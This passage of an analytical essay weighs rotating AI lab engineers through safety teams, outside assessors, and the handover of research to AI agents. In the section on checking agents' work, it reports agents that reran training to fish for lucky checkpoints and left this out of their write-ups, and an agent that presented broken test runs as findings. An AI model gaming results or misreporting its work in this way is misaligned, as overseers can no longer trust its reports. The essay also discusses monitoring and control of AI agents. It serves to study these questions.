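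The largest category is also one of the most useful commercially. Evaluation skills are commercially useful too, because an engineer who has learnt to get the best possible performance out of a model in a danger test can do the same for a product. Work on deliberately faulty models is less likely to improve a product. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little incentive to do it, but Anthropic has since published several such studies, including the one with the chocolate-loving model. Interpretability probably falls between evaluation and faulty-model work in commercial value. It may eventually show engineers how to build better models, but so far the largest gains have come from better use of data and computing power.

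Remmelt Ellen goes further and argues that safety researchers shouldn't work at frontier labs at all. He writes in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that tools for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn those models into products. He adds that colleagues who hear about research on a dangerous ability can get the idea of building it. With rotation, more colleagues would hear about such research.

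His argument is weaker against rotation than it first appears, because Ruth already works at the lab. She can read the safety team's published papers and probably attend its talks. A rotation would mainly give her practical knowledge and unpublished results. But those might be the most valuable part, since Delaney and colleagues note that companies may withhold research that makes models both safer and more capable, to avoid helping competitors.

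Rotation can also draw safety researchers into capabilities work. Once the alignment team has hosted Ruth, its best reinforcement-learning researcher will know her manager, who may ask to borrow him before a deadline. Ellen warns that managers can order safety staff to do work they never agreed to. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on its Gemini models, but couldn't confirm it.

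A lab could prevent such borrowing by letting the head of safety refuse any request for staff. This is harder when safety and capabilities teams report to the same research managers, as they may at OpenAI since it merged the two organisations.

### Would engineers raise concerns sooner?

Supporters of rotation can reply that an engineer who understands the risks will make safer choices in her own work. Ruth makes many small decisions that no safety team reviews, such as whether to let a model keep trying after it has failed a hundred times.

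A commenter who disagreed with Ellen gave two reasons to want worried people in capabilities teams. First, they see work that the safety team may not know about. Second, colleagues can easily dismiss a warning from an "AI safety person", because worrying is that person's job. They will find it harder to dismiss a warning about a training run from an engineer like Ruth, who understands training.

The commenter was talking about people who were already worried when they took the job. A rotation would have to make engineers worried, or at least teach them to recognise a danger. In reply to a similar point, Ellen said that staff can believe their company is contributing to the risk of human extinction and still carry on, because everyone around them does.

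The letter that lab employees signed in July suggests many engineers are already worried. They may need to know what to report, and to whom, more than they need persuading.

Rotation could even make Ruth less careful. If she spends three months watching competent people run tests that nearly always come out well, she may conclude that the problem is being handled well. None of the studies cited here measures how time on a safety team changes engineers' attitudes. A survey wouldn't settle the question, because people who have just finished a rotation know which answers sound responsible.

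A lab could instead observe what people do by slipping a record of suspicious model behaviour into the normal work of 20 engineers who had rotated and 20 who were still waiting for a place. It would then compare how many in each group reported it and how long they took. If the groups did equally well, the remaining argument for rotation would be that it prepares staff for an emergency.

### Visitors in place of a team

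Newcomers take up experts' time, and a visitor who doesn't want to be there may take up more of it while producing less. Visitors also leave just as they become useful. The team may then divide its work into pieces that suit visitors and put off its hardest projects, because those take longer than a three-month rotation.

The larger danger is that the programme makes a lab's safety effort look bigger than it is. With 60 permanent safety staff and 42 visitors at any time, a lab could truthfully announce that more than 100 people work on safety. If it then let the permanent team shrink to 40, it could still announce more than 80. Ellen calls this kind of thing "safety-washing" and argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers and lobby politicians. To allay suspicion, a lab could publish the number of permanent safety staff separately every year.

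### The same money spent on permanent staff

Rotating 200 engineers and giving them refreshers takes as much work each year as about 26 full-time staff do. A lab could instead employ 26 more permanent safety researchers. The assumptions are that these researchers cost the same as engineers, that each newcomer in a pause needs the amounts of help assumed earlier, and that the safety team spends half its time on mentoring.

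| | Rotate 200 engineers | Hire 26 safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safety work in an ordinary year | About 5 person-years | About 26 person-years |
| Newcomers the team could absorb in a pause | 300 | 215 |
| Experienced staff left for research in the pause | 30 | 43 |
| Newcomers' output in a three-month pause | 650 person-months | About 320 person-months |

Rotation does better during the pause. Newcomers would do twice as much work, mainly because 200 of them would already know the team. The lab would gain about 290 months of work, even after allowing for the extra research a larger permanent team could do. But in every ordinary year before the pause, the permanent researchers would have done about 250 months more work than the visitors.

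If the chance of a pause is 10% a year, a month of safety work during the pause would have to be worth almost nine times as much as an ordinary month for rotation to be a net benefit. If a pause is certain to come just after the programme trains its first 200 people, which takes three years, it would have to be worth only about two and a half times as much.

This comparison slightly overstates the case for hiring, because the 26 researchers would need mentoring too, and good ones are hard to find. Fellowships such as MATS get plenty of applicants, but few could replace a senior researcher. A lab that can't find 26 suitable people might sensibly hire ten and rotate a small group of engineers.

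The lab could instead embed its 26 new researchers in capabilities teams, which would put one researcher with about every 19 engineers. They could catch faults during ordinary training, without waiting for a pause. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case for outside evaluators. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

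However, an embedded researcher works all year alongside the people whose work he reviews, so he may find it harder to criticise them than a visitor to the safety team would. He could also leak held-out tests just as easily as a visitor. He should therefore neither decide whether the finished model is safe nor know what is in those tests.

### Assessors from outside

Some of these problems are easier to solve with people who don't work for the lab. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies.

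Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic can redact certain kinds of confidential information in METR's reports but can't block publication. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, although the companies give it free use of their models.

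METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An engineer on loan from the team that built those models would have found it harder to say so.

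Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the assessors could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular investigation:

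- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it accepts no payment, that OpenAI must approve the staff it sends, and that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
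- Goodfire is studying the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Sam Altman promised in September that outsiders would get the same access as employees, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable to employees' access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the investigations but thinks they fall short of the promise and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Many safety researchers agree that the programme falls short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo Research was saying that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's investigation and that Apollo might be unable to reach a firm conclusion.

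Outsiders have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman argues that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and he notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of its evaluators, in 2025. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another evaluator, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

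Outside assessors could make a rotation programme safer. They could keep a set of tests that nobody at the lab has seen, and check any verdict that visiting engineers had helped prepare. Both tasks require few people, but the assessors would need the right to run their tests whenever they chose. Six people from METR can't do the work of 300 engineers, so outside assessors couldn't replace rotation in an emergency.

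### When each objection is strong or weak

A programme for 50 volunteers could avoid most of these problems with a few rules. That would be much harder in a compulsory programme for all 500 engineers, because it would have to keep so many people away from secret tests and from judging their own work.

| Objection | Strong if | Weak if |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors will be lenient | They help decide whether their own team's model is safe, and their usual manager knows what they said | They build tests and explain failures, while permanent staff or outsiders give the verdict |
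| Secret tests will leak | Many visitors see the real tests and go straight back to writing training tasks | Visitors use a practice version, and the lab regularly compares old tests with new ones |
| Safety methods will speed up capabilities work | Visitors learn unpublished ways to get more out of a model | They study deliberately faulty models or use methods that are already public |
| Capabilities teams will borrow safety staff | The same managers set priorities for both | The head of safety can refuse |
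| Visitors will dilute the team | They are numerous or reluctant, and the permanent team is shrinking | They are few and willing, and the permanent team is growing |

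## Does training people still matter when AI does much of the research?

The comparison between rotating engineers and hiring researchers leaves out AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing code and running experiments. In an emergency, a lab could move its agents and chips from capabilities work to safety research within hours. It wouldn't have to wait three months for engineers to settle in, or risk them resigning over the value of their shares. If agents do most of the research, a few hundred retrained engineers might add very little.

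### Clymer's handover and Cotra's short window

In 2025 Josh Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, described how human researchers might become obsolete at an imaginary lab called Magma. AI agents would first speed up the software side of AI research about threefold, and later do all of it. The lab would then start deferring to the agents on how fast to build more powerful models. For a while, people might still discover that this had been a mistake and recover, but after that the technical staff would have almost no influence.

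In Clymer's account, Magma can hand over the job of making superhuman AI safe once it has AI agents that would finish the job as well as people could have. These agents would have to be at least as trustworthy as human developers and the institutions that hold them to account, and at least as capable in everything that matters for safety, including wisdom.

Clymer expected most safety progress to come shortly before the handover. If agents made research ten times faster for eight months, the lab would do more than six years' work. But he thought labs would waste much of the agents' help if it arrived suddenly, because very few people had thought hard about how to evaluate safety. This is a reason to train people in evaluation beforehand, even if agents eventually replace them.

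Ajeya Cotra of METR is also worried about the time available. She said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, recorded in October 2025, that the automation of AI research might come only a year or less before uncontrollably powerful AI. In that window, labs would have to move enormous amounts of AI labour from making AI smarter to alignment, defence against biological and cyber attacks, and better collective decision-making. An engineer who needed three months to learn the work would spend a quarter of a one-year window learning it.

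### How much AI did by late 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure for Claude's share.

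These figures count code, which is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. Claude at least collaborated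 on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude models did the rating, so a blind spot they share could distort the result. Outsiders have not settled the matter either. METR found several plausible interpretations for much of the evidence that it saw inside Anthropic but could not publish.

The research group Epoch AI got less impressive results when it tested models on its own work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee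 standard on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

Epoch also tested whether models could invent a training method that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, without internet access, and compared their results with a recent human-invented method that neither had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that already knew the human method still could not match it, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

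This was a single invention, and the two models that had to work without knowing the answer are no longer the latest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that measuring what models can do is becoming harder. The mistakes agents made this autumn are therefore a poor basis for a lab to plan a three-year rotation programme.

### Learning an unfamiliar codebase

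Agents are already good at one part of ramp-up, which is learning to navigate other people's software. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and it found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two or three days. If Ruth had just joined the alignment team, an agent could help her with the team's code in the same way.

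Better models also help people do more in their first hours on a problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

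Nobody has measured whether agents shorten ramp-up on a safety team by that much, but the number serves as an illustration. Suppose, as before, that an engineer needs three months to reach normal output without a rotation and one month with it. The table shows the extra work she would do because of the rotation.

| | In OpenAI's six-week slowdown | In a three-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up as assumed earlier | 12 days | 21 days |
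| Everyone ramps up 1.8 times as fast | 11 days | 12 days |
| Agents get everyone up to speed in one month | None | None |

In a short emergency, faster learning hardly reduces the value of a rotation, because an untrained engineer would still spend most of the emergency learning. In a longer pause, faster learning reduces the value by almost half. The last row shows the sceptic's case, in which agents teach an untrained engineer everything she would have learnt from a rotation. That is plausible for software skills but much less so for judging whether a result is believable.

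Agents could also relieve mentors by answering simple questions, but this reduces contact between colleagues. An Anthropic employee remarked that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that each request to Claude is a lost chance to work with a person. If Ruth asked an agent everything, she might finish her rotation without knowing whom to call in an emergency. A lab could avoid this by having her work through at least some problems with a colleague.

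### What an absent engineer costs now

If Ruth mainly writes code, her absence sets her team back less than the earlier formula implies, because a colleague can give her tasks to agents and review what they produce. If she spends her day directing agents, her absence may set the team back more than the formula implies. Anthropic notes that each of its engineers and researchers now directs far more work than before, and while Ruth is away, somebody else has to set her agents' tasks and catch their mistakes.

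How much output Ruth's team loses when she rotates out then depends on what limits its work. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If Ruth is one of five fully occupied people who review everything the team's agents write, the team loses a fifth of its output without her, however many agents it runs. If a shortage of chips is delaying its experiments instead, her colleagues have time to cover for her and the team loses almost nothing. A lab could reduce the output it loses to rotation by taking people first from teams that are short of chips.

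The safety team would also get more from her visit, because she would direct agents there too. Her return might be harder, because at eight times the 2024 rate, her colleagues would each contribute as much code in three months as they once did in two years. Agents could summarise the changes for her, but half a month now looks too short for her to readjust. Her knowledge of the safety team's code would go out of date just as fast.

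### Choosing the questions and checking the answers

Agents do best when somebody has already defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents devised training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the behaviour, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not trained against.

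In another project, Anthropic's agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

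In a crisis, a safety team may have no agreed way to score its AI agents' work. If a model might be deceiving people, someone has to decide what evidence would show it and which possible explanation to test first, because adding more agents doesn't help if they are working on the wrong question.

Someone also has to check the AI agents' work. In Epoch's test of invention, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look good. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. On a safety team, an agent could do the same with a deception test and present the luckiest run as proof that a model was honest.

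Honest mistakes can be just as misleading. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator who knows to look for broken tests would probably have caught this. Other agents might have missed it, since Hong and colleagues found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

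People can check only a tiny part of what agents do. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends about 50 of them to people, according to IT之家. Whether that is enough depends on how well the software ranks the rest. An engineer with some auditing experience could test the ranking by regularly reading a random sample of the low-ranked transcripts.

Judgement may not stay scarce for long. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had done badly, the test can't show that Claude has better judgement overall, but it does suggest the models are improving.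 In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. A programme that began in January 2027 and took three years to rotate everyone would finish at the end of 2029, a year later.

This favours training a small group soon over a slow programme for everyone. Even if agents develop excellent judgement, somebody has to establish that they have it before the lab defers to them, and in Clymer's account people have little time to correct a mistake afterwards.

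### What Ruth would learn on a rotation

A rotation designed for this kind of work would spend less time on the safety team's software, which agents can explain, and more on testing agents' conclusions. Ruth's mentor might give her six agent-written research reports, three of them seriously flawed. In one, the agent has reported only its best run. In another, a fault in the test looks like a discovery about the model. She would have to decide which conclusions to trust and ask for the evidence needed to settle each case. Permanent staff could judge the same reports so the lab could compare their verdicts with hers.

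She would also practise turning vague worries, such as whether a model hides its mistakes, into experiments for agents to run, each with a score and a held-out test. If the score improved but the held-out results did not, she would know the agents had satisfied her instructions without solving the problem.

Choosing which worry to investigate is harder to teach. Hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research found the same of research taste in general. After three months, Ruth might be good at checking results but not ready to set a research agenda. She could still be very useful in an emergency if experienced researchers chose the questions and engineers like her checked the answers. Researchers who already direct agents in capabilities work would probably learn to do this fastest.

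Agents could also make it harder for researchers to develop judgement. Junior researchers learn partly by making mistakes in small experiments and working out what went wrong. If an agent runs every experiment, a visitor could spend three months passing its answers to her mentor. A lab should have her run a few experiments herself, even though an agent would be quicker.

### Would a lab redirect its agents?

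A lab might not assign its agents to safety work. 80,000 Hours notes that redirecting AI labour is central to the companies' safety plans, but that none of them has committed to a particular fraction of it. Competition could be most intense just when AI begins to improve itself. Labs already assign most of their many excellent human researchers to capabilities, and a lab with a rival a few months behind could easily divide its agents the same way.

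If agents accelerate all research equally, devoting a constant share of a lab's effort to alignment, such as 5%, might be enough for alignment to keep pace with capabilities. Alignment might even gain ground in a chip shortage, which would slow capabilities work more, since Anthropic says safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models does. But a constant share is enough only if alignment doesn't become much harder as models improve. OpenAI did shift computing power to safety in August, but its own security was at stake and the move wasn't about to let a rival overtake it.

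Training staff doesn't resolve this doubt, because the same managers would still decide how to use the agents and chips. Ruth could know which question 10,000 agents should be working on and have no authority over any of them. A published minimum share for safety, which outside assessors could check, would address the problem more directly. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power, but safety work needs less of it, so a lab would also have to report what its agents were working on. If staff were trained, managers at least couldn't use the excuse that nobody was available to supervise the agents' safety research.
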